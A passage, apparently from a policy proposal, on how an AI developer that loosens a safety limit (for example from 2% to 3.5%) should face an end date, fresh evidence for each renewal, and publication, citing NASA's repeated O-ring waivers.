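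The end date keeps a loosened limit from becoming the starting point for the next one. A developer that wants a limit above 3.5% when the year ends has to justify the full increase from 2%. NASA's six consecutive waivers of the O-ring constraint show how easily renewal becomes a habit, so the developer should have to present new evidence for each renewal and publish how many times it has renewed the loosened limit.

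The procedure is easiest to avoid before a miss. A developer that expects to fail can loosen the limit before training starts and never record a failure, or loosen it after a comfortable pass, when nobody is paying attention. Steps 5 to 8 should therefore apply whenever a developer loosens a limit, even if it hasn't missed that limit. The developer can skip these steps when it tightens a limit, but it should still publish the change, because if the new limit is too strict to keep, it will soon have a reason to ask for a looser one.
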